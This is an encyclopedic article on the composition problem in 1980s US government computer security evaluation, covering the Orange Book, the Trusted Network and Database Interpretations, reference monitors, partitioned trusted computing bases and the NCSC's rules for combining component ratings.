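# The Trusted Network and Database Interpretations and the problem of composing evaluated components

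## What the Orange Book evaluated, and what it left out

In computer security, the composition problem is how to determine the security of a system from separate assessments of its parts. It became a practical problem for the United States government in the 1980s, after the Department of Defense began rating commercial computers by how far it could trust them with classified information. The ratings suited a complete computer from a single manufacturer. But customers were connecting machines from several makers into networks and running one firm's database on another firm's operating system, and someone had to decide what the ratings of the parts showed about the combined system. Developers who build AI agents from separately assessed models and tools now face the same kind of problem.

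The Department of Defense (1985) set out its scheme in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, which replaced an edition of 15 August 1983. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), a Defense Department body established in January 1981 at Fort Meade, Maryland, carried out the evaluations. It also published two documents that extended the criteria. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), or TNI, covered networks, and the *Trusted Database Management System Interpretation of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or TDI, covered databases and other applications.

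### Secrets on a shared machine

American classified information is designated Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. People who work with computers add an unofficial fourth designation, Unclassified, for everything else. A person's clearance sets the highest designation he or she may see. Information may also belong to categories, such as cryptography or nuclear matters, which are unranked and require separate authorisation.

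A sensitivity level is a pair (c, K), where c is a classification and K is a set of categories. One level (c₁, K₁) *dominates* another (c₂, K₂) exactly when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ contains every category in K₂. Top Secret with the nuclear category dominates Secret with the nuclear category, but Top Secret with no categories does not. A person cleared to Top Secret with no categories therefore may not read a Secret nuclear file, although Top Secret is the higher classification.

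Mandatory access control is the set of rules that a computer enforces by comparing such labels. A program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's. The writing rule, which lets a program send information up but never down, is meant to stop a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function. Suppose a user with a Secret clearance runs a text editor that quietly copies whatever he opens into an Unclassified file. The reading rule alone would not prevent the leak, because he is entitled to read the original and an uncleared colleague is entitled to read the copy. The writing rule blocks the copy. Both rules come from a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the Air Force in the 1970s.

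Discretionary access control uses names instead of labels, and the user who controls a file decides which other users may have it. It implements the need-to-know principle, under which even a cleared person should see only what the job requires. The word "discretionary" can mislead. The Department of Defense pointed out that its regulations make the need-to-know test compulsory, and that the discretion lies in judging who passes it.

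Two cases in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (1992), a technical report Mario Tinto wrote for the NCSC, show why a computer has to enforce security itself. In the first, everyone who uses a machine holds a Secret clearance. Locks and guards are enough, because anyone who can reach a terminal is allowed to see everything on it. In the second, one user holds a Secret clearance and another holds none. Physical barriers don't help, because the uncleared user is allowed in the building, so only mechanisms within the computer can keep him from the Secret files. Tinto called this the problem of sharing and noted that it isn't specifically military, since two companies that keep private material on one machine also face it.

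### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Early efforts to secure shared computers relied on attacking them, repairing the flaws found, and attacking again. Each round exposed more flaws. Tinto objects that nobody can tell when this process is finished, because a test that finds nothing may reflect the limits of the tester's skill and stamina more than the quality of the system.

A 1972 study for the Air Force by James P. Anderson's company proposed a general solution, the reference monitor. Anderson divided the contents of a computer into subjects, which are roughly programs running on behalf of people, and objects, which hold information. The reference monitor is an abstract machine that stands between them and checks each attempted access against a set of rules. Anyone who builds a real one has to show three things about it:

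- it checks every access, with no way round it;
- no user or program can tamper with it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last of these addresses the complaint about endless repair. Nobody can examine a whole operating system exhaustively, but examiners might be able to examine all of a small mechanism on which everything else depends.

The Department of Defense wanted to rate ordinary commercial products as well, including many whose protective code was too large or too tangled to analyze completely. It therefore used a broader term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces a system's security policy. The TCB may be a compact kernel or most of the operating system. By the Department's definition, correct enforcement depends solely on the mechanisms within the TCB and on administrators entering the right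 parameters, such as each user's clearance. Anything outside the TCB can be faulty or hostile without endangering the policy. An evaluator can therefore ignore the rest of the machine, provided the TCB's boundary has been drawn correctly.

A covert channel lets a program pass information in breach of the policy by means other than an ordinary read or write. For example, a program might fill disk space that another program can measure, or vary its use of the processor so that another program runs faster or slower. The Department regarded a rate above 100 bits per second, about the speed of many terminals at the time, as high, and a rate below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

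### What a rating meant

The criteria require both security features and assurance, meaning evidence that the features work. Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it. Division D, the lowest, is for products that went through evaluation but failed to reach any class.

| Class | Name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Login; users control access to their files by individual or by group |
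| C2 | Controlled access protection | Control down to the single user; an audit trail; clearing of storage before reuse |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels; mandatory access control; a stated model of the policy |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model; modular design; a search for covert channels; separate operator and administrator roles |
| B3 | Security domains | A minimal and simple TCB; alerts on suspicious events; secure recovery after a failure |
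| A1 | Verified design | Formal methods to show that the specification agrees with the policy model; formal analysis of covert channels |

For a product in division C, the Orange Book's testing guidelines called for a team of at least two people to spend one to three months on testing, repeat the developer's own tests and devise at least five attacks of its own. For division B, they called for at least fifteen attacks and two to four months of testing. The Department accepted that no series of tests on something as complicated as a computer could be exhaustive. Confidence in the higher classes had to come from the structure of the design and analysis of it, so evaluators needed to see inside the product. Each rating applied to one release of the software on one hardware base.

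An Orange Book evaluation also did not cover any particular installation. The Department of Defense distinguished three decisions, and the later Interpretations repeat the distinction almost word for word. In *product evaluation*, the NCSC examined a product without regard to where it would be used, and published a class together with a report on strengths and weaknesses. *Certification* is a technical evaluation of an actual system against the security requirements of its own mission. *Accreditation* is the official approval to operate that system with sensitive information, and it also considers matters outside product evaluation, such as the site, the staff and the procedures.

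Suppose the NCSC rates an operating system B1, and an air base buys it to hold Confidential and Secret files for users with different clearances. Before the base can use the system, certifiers there must examine it as installed, with the NCSC's report as one of their inputs, and a named official, the Designated Approving Authority, must accept the risk. If the base has bought a network of such products, the certifiers have a separate report for each product and need a way to judge the whole network from those reports.

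### Parts from different makers

The Orange Book's preface applies the criteria to the whole set of components in a trusted system, not necessarily to each one. Some components may be completely untrusted, and others may have a lower or higher class than the product they belong to. A system's class therefore cannot simply be the lowest or the highest among its parts, and the preface gives no rule for deriving it from theirs. From C1 upwards, the vendor had to describe the interfaces between the modules of the TCB, but as documentation for a single product.

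The gap did little harm while that product came from one company. According to Tinto, evaluators had treated a TCB as indivisible, and the procedure assumed an operating system from one manufacturer, who could supply all the evidence, including evidence about the hardware. The evaluators examined the whole, so they didn't need to infer anything about it from its parts.

Networks violated the assumption in several ways. A packet switch, which passes messages along, may have no users to log in and no files for anyone to own. Class C2 requires a login, access control for individual users and an audit trail, so a switch would fail on its own, even though the network may need none of these from it if the computers at either end supply them. Good ratings for those computers, however, do not cover what happens between them. The National Computer Security Center singled out two differences between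 a network and a stand-alone machine: a network's communication paths are vulnerable, and its components run at the same time without a common clock. Different authorities may also own and accredit different parts. The Center conceded that in some such cases the official who approves the network has to judge its security without an evaluation of the whole network.

Vendors sold the same component for use in many networks. Evaluating each network from scratch would have repeated the analysis of that component every time, so the Center wanted to analyze it once and reuse the result.

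For databases, the problem was mainly one of evidence. According to the National Computer Security Center, few people in the 1970s worked on databases for users with different clearances, because it seemed impossible to build a credible one on an untrusted operating system. By the mid-1980s, trusted operating systems were coming onto the market, and database companies could build on them. But an operating system controls access to whole files, while database users share rows and columns within a file. If access to some rows or columns must be restricted, the database program has to do it. The program then enforces part of the security policy, so it belongs to the TCB.

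The existing procedure then required the database company to submit evidence for the entire TCB, most of which it had not built. According to Tinto, the company would have to produce confidential information about another firm's operating system and hardware, which it might be unable to obtain or legally barred from releasing, and the evaluators would have to re-examine an operating system they had already rated. Similar waste could occur whenever a vendor improved a rated product or offered one system on a range of hardware.

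### The composition problem and the two Interpretations

Tinto worded the problem most sharply when discussing the database case. He asked under what conditions it is possible "to determine the global characteristics of a system" from "the separate assessment of distinguishable parts". His introduction has a looser version, which also includes the task of bringing the components together. The stricter version is more useful because asking for conditions allows for the answer that, under many conditions, the global characteristics cannot be determined this way.

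In the composition problem, a system consists of parts A₁ to Aₙ, joined in an arrangement J. Evaluators have established some property pᵢ of each part Aᵢ, but the buyer cares about a property P of the whole system, such as that no uncleared user can obtain a Secret file. A solution would identify properties pᵢ and arrangements J that together guarantee P, so that nobody has to re-examine the inside of each part. The Orange Book defined P for a range of classes and explained how to establish it for an undivided product. It had no separate rating for a part that performs only some of the security functions, and no theory of how J affects P.

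The NCSC's first attempt to supply them was the TNI, dated 31 July 1987. The Center issued it for a trial period of at least a year, during which it planned to evaluate several networks and hold workshops before publishing a revision. Alfred Arsenault of the NCSC chaired the working group. Its other members were Robert Morris and Jack Moskowitz, also of the NCSC; Marshall Abrams, Jonathan Millen and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor; Roger Schell of Gemini Computers; and Stephen Walker of Trusted Information Systems. Several had helped develop the ideas that the TNI extended. Schell was one of the Orange Book's original architects, and LaPadula co-wrote the model behind its mandatory rules.

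The TDI followed in April 1991, also for a trial of at least a year. It grew out of a workshop that the NCSC held in Baltimore in June 1986, and a working group took it through three drafts with public review. It is harder to establish who wrote it, because the acknowledgments thank researchers, companies and officials in general but name nobody. The first part of the TDI covers systems built from components of any kind, and only the second is specific to databases. The NCSC acknowledged that there was no widely accepted way to assess the trust of components separately and combine the results, and that this could not yet be done at all for an arbitrary collection of components. It therefore restricted the TDI to components that met a strict definition, which it called TCB subsets.

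Tinto read the TNI and the TDI as complementary, each suited to a different kind of structure. In both cases, he wanted designers to divide the overall policy among the parts before anyone built them. The TDI addresses layers. A database relies on the operating system beneath it, and nobody can show that the database works correctly without assuming that the operating system does. The dependence runs one way, so an evaluator can finish with the lower layer before looking at the upper one. The TNI addresses cooperating peers that divide the work. One component may identify users, a second control access and several others keep the audit records, and none has privileges over the rest. The evaluator has to check that the components together cover the whole policy, that each does its own share correctly, and that those which rely on one another communicate correctly. Tinto considered layers simpler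 to analyse, although the NCSC had addressed peers first.

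## A network treated as one trusted system

The National Computer Security Center reserved Orange Book classes for what it called a *single trusted system*, a network that one authority accredits as a unit, with one security policy and a common level of trust throughout. If several agencies own the information, their officials may share the decision, but they still approve the network as a whole. The Center's examples included packet-switching networks, local area networks, private telephone exchanges and even a single computer running several virtual machines. The Center had other rules for networks that grow out of systems different officials have already approved, where the owners merely agree on what their machines may exchange.

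A network needs a security policy before it can be evaluated. The Center wanted organisations to agree on the policy in terms of people and information, with as little computer jargon as possible. It thought agreement would be fairly easy for mandatory rules, since each organisation need only decide which outside clearances to accept and for what information. Discretionary rules are harder to merge, because organisations group their users differently and differ on how far one user may pass permission to another. The Center expected the supporting rules for login and audit to be even harder to agree on.

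A single trusted system also has one trusted computing base (TCB), which the Center named the *network trusted computing base*, or NTCB. It comprises all the security-relevant parts of the network, wherever they are. The portion inside one component is that component's *NTCB partition*. Partitions do not overlap, and together they cover the whole NTCB. Some components have no partition, and a partition need not be a complete TCB. For example, one machine might only collect audit records. But the sponsor, the firm or agency that presents the network for evaluation, has to show that the components' policies together make up the network's policy.

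Suppose that a computer with a B2 rating joins such a network. According to the Center, the TCB that evaluators have already examined is the same as the computer's NTCB partition only if they rated the computer for the policy that the network's designers have allocated to it. If the designers want the computer to encrypt what it sends, for example, the encryption mechanism belongs to its NTCB partition, although the earlier evaluation may not have covered any such mechanism. The Center also held that, even when the TCB and the partition match, nothing about the network's class can be inferred in advance from the computer's class.

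### Why the architecture comes first

The Center would not evaluate a network, or any component of one, until the sponsor had supplied a *network security architecture and design*. The architecture sets out the policies, objectives and protocols, and the design specifies the interfaces and services that the components must provide. Evaluators had to examine both to determine whether a network built to the specifications could be trusted. Agreement on an architecture is not enough, because two designs can follow the same architecture and still be unable to work together.

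This has to come first because a component can pass or fail only against the duties assigned to it. A packet switch with no login, for example, is defective only if the design makes it responsible for identifying users.

Tinto admitted that dividing the policy first redefines the composition problem. Evaluators then only have to determine whether the parts of the policy combine into the original policy. He saw no point in asking what policy is enforced by connecting arbitrary components, such as a video recorder, a carburettor and a toaster. On his account, components can be shown to fit together because designers derived each one's specification from the properties they wanted in the system.

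In the earlier notation, the designers start with the property P and the arrangement J and work back to the properties pᵢ. This is a sensible way to build a network, but it is less useful to a buyer who already owns the parts, whose pᵢ are already fixed. An evaluation made for one architecture applies to another only to the extent that the new architecture gives the component the same duties and interfaces. Reusing components across many networks therefore required some standard ways of dividing duties, which the Center tried to provide by rating components separately.

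### Requirements on the parts and on the whole

The Center rejected the simpler test of checking whether every component satisfies a requirement, writing that this is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the network to satisfy it.

The case against sufficiency concerns label integrity, the requirement that a sensitivity label accurately and unambiguously represent the level of the data it accompanies. Suppose two computers each meet this requirement and exchange labelled files over a direct connection. To fill in the Center's example, suppose also that one numbers the levels from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret, while the other numbers them from 0 for Top Secret to 3 for Unclassified. The first computer sends a Top Secret file with the label 3. The second, following its own convention, reads the file as Unclassified and gives it to an uncleared user.

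Testing either machine alone would not reveal this flaw, because it lies in the relation between the two. The Center therefore required uniform labelling throughout any network evaluated at class B1 or above. Components may store labels in different internal forms, but the protocol between them must represent each level in one way that both ends understand. Besides tests of each component, the Center called for integrated tests involving all the components that implement a security mechanism. The sponsor was to list the permitted configurations, including network sizes, and could then move between them without repeating the tests.

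A stronger requirement would prevent the problem in the example. If every component had to label data accurately in the network's common encoding, any two components that passed would interpret each other's labels correctly. But nobody can state this requirement, let alone test it, until the network has a common encoding, so it still depends on a network architecture.

The case against necessity uses the requirement, also from class B1, that a system support at least two sensitivity levels under mandatory access control. A network might contain several ordinary computers that cannot maintain labels, each working at a single level, some at Secret and others at Unclassified. The designers connect each computer to the network through a trusted interface unit, a small device that puts the right label on every outgoing message and checks the label on every incoming one. Each computer then receives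 only messages it is allowed to have, so the network supports two levels although no host in it does.

The interface units now need privileges to do what the hosts cannot. The network carries messages of every level, so the Center treated each unit's connection to it as if it were at the highest level present. The unit in front of an Unclassified host has to read from that connection and pass some of what it reads down to the host. It therefore contains a trusted subject, a program exempt from the rule against writing down because evaluators rely on it not to misuse the exemption. If the program misreads the label on a Secret message, no other mechanism prevents the message from reaching the Unclassified host.

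Rushby and Randell (1983) had already described one such design in *A Distributed Secure System*. Each computer in the network ran standard UNIX and served a single security partition, while separate specialised processors controlled access to the partitions and the flow of information between them. They claimed that the system was efficient, cheap and demonstrably secure. The design is attractive because evaluators can concentrate on a few small devices and need not evaluate the large operating systems.

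Some requirements do apply to every part. The Center required each NTCB partition to protect its own code and data from tampering and to clear the storage it controls before another program reuses it. No partition can do these things for a distant one. But the two counterexamples refute the general rule, and with it any procedure that rates a network by checking each component against the same list.

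### Four premises and a conclusion

The Center still had to justify describing mechanisms scattered over many machines as *one* trusted computing base. It did so in Appendix B of the TNI, with an argument from four premises, which it called axioms:

1. Each subject stays within one component throughout its lifetime.
2. A subject can directly access only objects in its own component.
3. Each component has a reference monitor that checks every access made there, and all the monitors enforce the same access control policy.
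4. The channels between components do not compromise the security of the information they carry.

The conclusion is that the component monitors, taken together, form a reference monitor for the network.

The intended argument is as follows. Let Sᵢ be the set of subjects in component i, Oᵢ the set of its objects and Mᵢ its monitor. If subjects never move between components and never access objects outside their own, then every access in the network is by a subject in some Sᵢ to an object in the corresponding Oᵢ, and Mᵢ checks it. If nobody can tamper with any individual monitor, nobody can tamper with the collection. A reference monitor must also be simple enough to analyse. The Center argued that evaluators can establish the correctness of each monitor separately, and that the ban on access across components prevents any further complexity.

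The last step is less secure than the others. If every monitor is correct, the conclusion follows, but high confidence in each monitor does not justify equally high confidence in the conclusion. Suppose that evaluators are 99 per cent sure of each of fifty monitors and that the possible errors are independent. They should then be only about 60 per cent sure that all fifty are correct, as the conclusion requires. The argument also gives no reason to expect that one faulty monitor would do only local damage.

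The premise that subjects stay on one host is true almost by definition, though it seems false when a user at one host runs a program on another. It holds because the Center defined a subject as a process together with its domain, the set of things the process can reach. The domain changes when execution begins on the second host, so a new subject comes into existence there and the old one does not move.

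But the second host must identify the user for whom the new subject acts, and it usually relies on a user identifier sent by the first host. The Center allowed components to pass on an authenticated identity without a second login, provided they protected it in transit, and acknowledged that this arrangement relies more on the source and the components along the path. If the first host misidentifies the user, the second host's monitor may check every access correctly and still admit the wrong person.

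**Access only to local objects.** Messages cross between components, but the Center described communication as copying information from an object at one end to an object at the other, and did not count information in transit as an object. The Center thought this legitimate as long as no subject can access the information before it reaches the receiving object. The premise does exclude machines that directly share memory.

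The Center required each monitor to decide from information held locally, because information about another machine's current state might be out of date by the time it arrived. Components run at the same time without a common clock, and messages may take an unpredictable time to arrive. The Center also required that a loss of communication between partitions never cause an incorrect access inside a component. It accepted some uncertainty in tracing actions to individuals, because time passes between a change in a group's membership and its enforcement.

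The premise that every component has a monitor appears to rule out the untrusted single-level hosts in the Center's own example. The Center accommodated them by allowing a degenerate monitor. If every subject and object in a machine has the same level, a mandatory monitor would never refuse anything, so the machine can equally well be described as having a monitor that does nothing or as having no monitor. The Center also relaxed the requirement of "the same access control policy" by letting each monitor enforce only the part of the policy that applies to its own component.

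For networks at class B2 and above, each component's monitor needs a formal model of its policy. The Center thought it too restrictive to require the same model for every component, or one overall model for the network. It asked instead for "convincing arguments" that each model correctly represents the network's policy as allocated to that component. Manufacturers can therefore choose the model that best suits their equipment, but the link between the formal models and the policy of the whole network, where composition takes place, may be informal.

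*Using Proven Reference Monitor Patterns for Security Evaluation* (Heckman and Schell, 2016) quotes Morrie Gasser's observation that, for mandatory rules, the only trusted control information the monitors have to exchange is the sensitivity level. The sender's kernel labels a message according to the level of the subject that created it, and the receiver's kernel uses the label to decide who may read the message. For some services, one label at the start of a connection is enough. Gasser added that the kernels must still trust each other to attach the labels and obey them. If one kernel labels Secret messages as Unclassified, every correctly working kernel that receives them will distribute them to uncleared users.

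### What the premise about channels assumes away

The premise that channels do not compromise their contents rules out most of the problems that distinguish a network from a single computer. Someone may tap a line or alter messages on it. Messages may disappear or go to the wrong machine, and noise may change one label into another. A program may also use the channel for covert signalling. The Center assumed that none of these problems occurred while it stated the main argument, and then explained how a sponsor could justify the assumption.

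The Trusted Network Interpretation called a channel *Security-Compliant* if enforcement of the network's policy depends only on characteristics of the channel that the evaluation covers or that the administrators' manual lists as conditions of installation. A sponsor can meet this definition by putting protection such as encryption in the partitions at the two ends, where evaluators will examine it, or by having the partitions keep sensitive or critical information off the channel. The sponsor can also state in the manual that the channel must have the required characteristics, and leave the accreditor to check that it does.

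The Center illustrates the last course with a pair of trusted processors, one in use and the other on standby, connected by a cable that carries security-critical data. The sponsor states that the cable must be reliable, free of noise and inside an area secured for the most sensitive information on the system. The evaluators check that the manual contains these conditions, and the accreditor checks that the cable meets them. The owner can later install a faster cable without a new evaluation, but the system must be accredited again.

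I see nothing improper in such an arrangement, but a rating obtained in this way is conditional.

The evaluators have shown that the network enforces its policy if its channels meet the manual's requirements. Someone else has to establish that the channels meet them.

The premise is even harder to defend when a channel contains active parts. No subject can reach data in transit through a plain cable, because the cable runs no programs, but a packet switch runs programs that handle every message. The Center conceded that its treatment of information in motion is invalid for channels with active parts, and required designers to divide such channels further until only simple ones remained.

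The Center gave the example of hosts at several security levels that communicate in the clear through one packet switch. The switch keeps the levels apart with internal labels on its ports. If the designers count the switch as a component, evaluators examine it, and the remaining channels are the lines from each host to the switch. The designers could instead count the switch as part of the channel and write in the manual that the connections between hosts must be secure. Evaluators would then not examine the switch, although the separation of levels depends on it. The Center called what is left "an uninteresting subset" of the intended system. The four premises allow a sponsor to draw the boundary there, so evaluators must check how the sponsor has divided the network before they can rely on the argument.

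### Cutting one computer into a network

The Center supported its conclusion with a thought experiment as well. It begins with a computer that evaluators could rate under the Orange Book, say at class B2. The computer has several processors on one bus, the shared set of wires that connects them, and they share memory and a single TCB. The experiment also supposes a network that satisfies the four premises. It then proceeds as follows:

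1. Simulate the network on the computer. Each component gets its own processor, which runs all of that component's subjects. Communication devices attached to the processors, with cables outside the computer, stand in for the network's connections.
2. Move each application's data into memory local to its processor. This changes nothing, because subjects in different components share no objects.
3. Give each processor its own copy of the TCB's code and the tables it uses. The processors would need common tables only for shared resources, and they have none.
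4. Cut the bus. Nothing travels over it any longer, since all communication between processors uses the outside cables.
5. Remove from each copy of the TCB the software for devices that its processor does not have.
6. Put each processor and its devices in a separate box.
7. Replace the TCB in any box, including the hardware, with one that has the same top-level specification and at least equal assurance, and that fully honours the protocols on its connections.

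The boxes now form the network that the experiment was meant to simulate. No single step seems to turn one TCB into several, so the Center concluded that the network has a single TCB divided into pieces. It regarded the argument as a constructive proof, "although informally stated", that the Orange Book's idea of a trusted computer already covers trusted networks.

The network in the experiment satisfies the four premises from the start, and the Center assumed that it was secure, so the experiment cannot support them. It can only show that the Orange Book's concepts still make sense when the machine is split into a network that satisfies the premises.

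The early steps also deal with an easy case. Until the processors are moved into separate boxes, every partition is a copy of one TCB from one maker, so all the partitions encode Top Secret the same way. Parts from different makers enter only when a TCB is replaced, and then on condition that the new one fully follows the protocols. The two computers with incompatible labels fail this condition. The experiment provides no way to check it, which leaves the hard part of the composition problem unsolved.

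In 1981, the computer scientist John Rushby had reasoned in the opposite direction, from distributed systems to single computers. He proposed that designers conceive a secure system as a distributed one from the beginning, with security coming partly from the physical separation of the components and partly from trusted functions in some of them. A security kernel would not enforce policy. It would only allow such a system to run on one processor, by making the shared computer behave like separate machines. The Center instead took the shared computer as its model, because evaluators could already rate one using the Orange Book, and gave each component's kernel a share of the policy to enforce.

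Five years later, in 1992, Tinto acknowledged that his own case for composition was largely an appeal to intuition. He wrote that some theoretical work existed for layered systems, but nobody had yet formally analyzed partitioned ones. Heckman and Schell are more confident and count the partitioned TCB as one of only two methods of composition that have been proven to work. Schell had helped write the TNI, and by "proven" they mean that engineers have built systems this way and evaluators have rated them. That record is good evidence that the method can be followed. Heckman and Schell also concede that nobody has found a general solution to the composition problem, and that there may not be one.

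### Access and information flow

Both of the Center's arguments aim to show that some monitor checks every attempt by a subject to access an object. The owner of a Secret file also wants to keep its contents from reaching uncleared people by any route.

In another of the Center's examples, hosts at various security levels send messages over a public network through trusted front-end processors, which encrypt them. A key distribution centre issues the keys and decides which front ends may share one. Each front end takes in classified text and puts out encrypted text that anyone may see, so it contains a trusted subject that reads high and writes low. A monitor can check that this subject has permission to do so, but not whether it has encrypted the message properly.

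For a network aiming at class A1, the Center therefore wanted further demonstrations that the front ends encrypt everything with the proper key and that the distribution centre lets them share keys only as its rules allow. It suggested stating both properties in terms of connections between hosts, which no single component contains. It compared trying to understand a protocol from each participant separately to reading a play whose lines have been sorted by character. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the hope that evaluators can examine each partition alone and add up the results.

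Even flawless encryption would not hide a message's length from the public network, or its destination, which the network needs to deliver it. A Trojan horse on a Secret host could therefore leak a Secret file by sending a short message for every 0 and a long one for every 1. At 200 messages a second, it would leak 200 bits a second. The Department of Defense considered a covert channel fast above 100. The monitors would not block the leak, because the program reads a file at its own level and sends Secret messages to another Secret host. Front ends could disguise the lengths by padding the messages, but the Center treated the concealment of traffic patterns as an additional service, which it assessed separately from the Orange Book class.

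The Center kept the Orange Book's requirement to search for covert channels from class B2 upwards. It warned that communication between components creates more of them, and named the information in message headers as one source. It assigned the search to the analysis of the software that drives each end of a channel. That analysis might well catch the Trojan horse's signals, but it is extra work, and its result does not follow from the four premises. Searching each component separately is also not always enough, because theorists were finding at about this time that components that each block such flows alone may permit them when joined.

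## Rating network components and combining the ratings

Appendix A of the TNI contains the National Computer Security Center's procedure for rating components separately and deriving the network's class from their ratings. Evaluators gave each component a class and a type, which recorded the security functions it performed. They then followed rules for deciding whether two components could be joined and what rating the combination received. The procedure was optional, since a sponsor could still submit a whole network at once.

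### What counts as a component

The Center defined a component as any part of a system that, by itself, provides all or some of the functionality the system needs. The definition is recursive, in that a component is either a single unit not worth dividing further or a collection of components, up to and including the entire system. A packet switch is a component, and so is the switch with three computers attached. The rules in Appendix A rely on this recursion, because joining two components produces another component with its own type and class, which designers can join to a third in the same way.

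Abrams, Child and colleagues (1990) set the definition aside in *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*. The Center issued the guideline as a companion to the TNI, to help officials decide how much protection a network needs. Two of its six authors, Abrams and Millen, had belonged to the TNI's working group. The six found that the TNI used "component" and "system" inconsistently. The TNI's introduction lets a component be a whole system, whereas its Appendix A concentrates on components that need others to supply what they lack. Appendix C, on connecting systems that officials have already approved, applies the word to complete computers that can work alone.

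Abrams and colleagues therefore redefined a component as a single physical unit that does not provide a complete set of services to its users. They called anything that can operate on its own a system or subsystem, depending on the observer. The vendor of a local area network may consider it a system, while the customer's network architect considers it one subsystem among several.

Their definition is easier to apply to a piece of equipment, but unlike the original, it isn't recursive. If designers join a login server, a file server and an audit machine, the result may offer a complete service and so no longer be a component. The rules in Appendix A make sense only under the original definition.

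### Four functions and fifteen types

Ideally, the Center wrote, evaluators would describe a component's security properties exactly. In practice it settled for a type, a class and a description of the architecture for which the component is intended. The type is made up of four letters:

- M, for mandatory access control;
- D, for discretionary access control;
- I, for identification and authentication of users;
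- A, for audit.

Four functions allow sixteen combinations. One of them is a component that performs none of the functions, which needs no evaluation and may still belong to a secure network if the architecture gives it no part of the policy to enforce. The other fifteen have these limits:

| Component types | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| M, MD, MI, MA, MDI, MDA, MIA, MIAD | B1 | A1 |
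| D, DI | C1 | C2+ |
| I | C1 | C2 |
| A, DA, IA, IAD | C2 | C2+ |

The limits on each type's rating come from the Orange Book. The lowest class is the first with a requirement for that type, and the highest is the one with the most demanding requirement. Mandatory control, for example, begins at B1. The Center created C2+ for D- and A-components that have the access control lists or real-time alarms of class B3 but lack the assurance that B3 requires for mandatory control. A C2+ D-component must meet the B3 requirement for access control and the C2 requirements for everything else, including testing and system architecture.

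The Center contradicted itself about I-components. One passage allows them ratings up to A1 because some of them handle information that the sensitivity labels depend on, but the table and the detailed requirements stop at C2. The lower limit fits the rest of the scheme better, because the Center made M-components responsible for establishing a user's clearance.

A component that does not provide a particular function must still cooperate with the components that do. An M-component, for instance, keeps no audit files, but it must generate audit records and provide a way to send them to a component that keeps them. If its covert channels are serious enough to need auditing, the records must cover possible use of those channels.

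### Which connections are allowed

The rules for mandatory control are the most specific. When two M-components exchange labelled data over a direct connection, they must use the same labelling protocol, and the ranges of levels at the two ends must match. From class B2 upwards, each connecting device has its own range, so engineers compare the ranges of the devices. A B1 component has no device labels, so engineers use the range of the whole component. For example, a B1 computer that handles Confidential and Secret data may not be connected to a B2 computer through a port set for Confidential to Top Secret unless an administrator narrows the port's range to Confidential and Secret.

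An M-component may have only a single-level connection to a component without mandatory control, and that connection must be set to the highest level of data the other component processes. If a file server without labels holds both Secret and Unclassified files, the rest of the network must treat everything from it as Secret.

For discretionary control, two connected D-components must use the same protocol to pass user identities to each other, and the protocol must be detailed enough to support the network's policy. The Center's example is a component that assigns one fixed identity to each port. Such a component can identify the host that sent a request but not the person, so it can support a policy that controls access by host but not by individual user. The designers must also show that the two components' discretionary policies together support the network's policy.

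Similarly, joined I-components must preserve the protocol for passing on login information, and joined A-components must preserve the protocol for receiving audit records. When designers combine an I-component with a D-component at class C2 or above, the combination must still be able to export the audit records generated in each part. It need not offer its login service to other components, but if it doesn't, it may be joined only to components that can identify users themselves.

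The Center claimed that its rules for mandatory control gave "a strong guarantee" that the network would enforce its mandatory policy if every connection obeyed them. For each of the other fourteen types, it warned that composition would require "significant engineering and system architectural consideration". The difference fits its view that discretionary policies are harder to merge than mandatory ones.

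### Calculating the combined class

Once the connections satisfy these rules, the rating is a matter of looking it up. If several components perform the same function, the combination takes the lowest class among them for that function. The Center gave separate rules for combining different functions:

| Components joined | Condition | Class of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| D and I | I is C1 | C1 |
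| D and I | I is C2 | The class of D |
| D and A | D is at least C2 | The lower of the two classes |
| I and A | I is at least C2 | The class of A |
| M and I | I is C2 | The class of M |
| M with D or A | D or A is C2 | B1 if M is B1, otherwise B2 |
| M with D or A | D or A is C2+ | The class of M |

Larger combinations must satisfy the rules for all the smaller ones they contain. A combination with all four functions reaches the class of its M-component if I is C2 and both D and A are C2+. If D or A is only C2, the combination cannot be rated above B2, because B3 is the first class to require the additional features that C2+ represents.

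A C2+ file server and a C1 login component form a combination rated C1, however good the server's access lists are. If the login component is rated C2, the combination is rated C2+.

The Center's example of an M-component is an A1 packet switch that recognises 16 levels and 64 categories. It connects B2 hosts, which handle both Secret and Top Secret data, to C2 hosts that each work at only one of those levels. Two of the C2 hosts collect the audit records. The network is rated B2 because that is the lowest class among the components that enforce mandatory control, and C2 components are sufficient for the other functions at that rating. The C2 hosts do not lower the rating to C2 because the network does not rely on them to separate levels.

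In another of its examples, a C2+ file server holds only Secret files and serves a B3 host and an A1 host. A C2 host identifies users, and a C2+ host collects audit records. The lowest mandatory rating is B3, and the other components are rated high enough to preserve it, so the network's rating is B3. If the file server were only C2, the network's rating would fall to B2. If a second A1 host replaced the B3 host, it would rise to A1.

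This last result is surprising, because the file server has passed only C2 testing. *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a National Computer Security Center document from about 1996, warns that a B1 product with one feature from B2 gives significantly less confidence in that feature than a B2 product would. The class of a product evaluated as a whole therefore describes the assurance of every feature, whereas the class of a network rated from components describes mandatory control, and the assurance of discretionary control may be several classes lower. The difference doesn't endanger the separation of levels, since the file server has only single-level connections. But an owner who cares mainly about need-to-know would learn more from the file server's own rating than from the network's.

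The Center seems to have miscalculated the overall class in its example of an I-component. In the example, terminals connect to a C2 machine that identifies their users, and the Center gives the overall class as B3. But its diagram also shows a B2 host, a C2 file server and a C2 audit host, and the rating of any one of these limits the network to B2.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Each rating rule applies only to components that designers have joined correctly. The classes supply some of the properties pᵢ of the parts, but someone still has to show that the arrangement J is acceptable.

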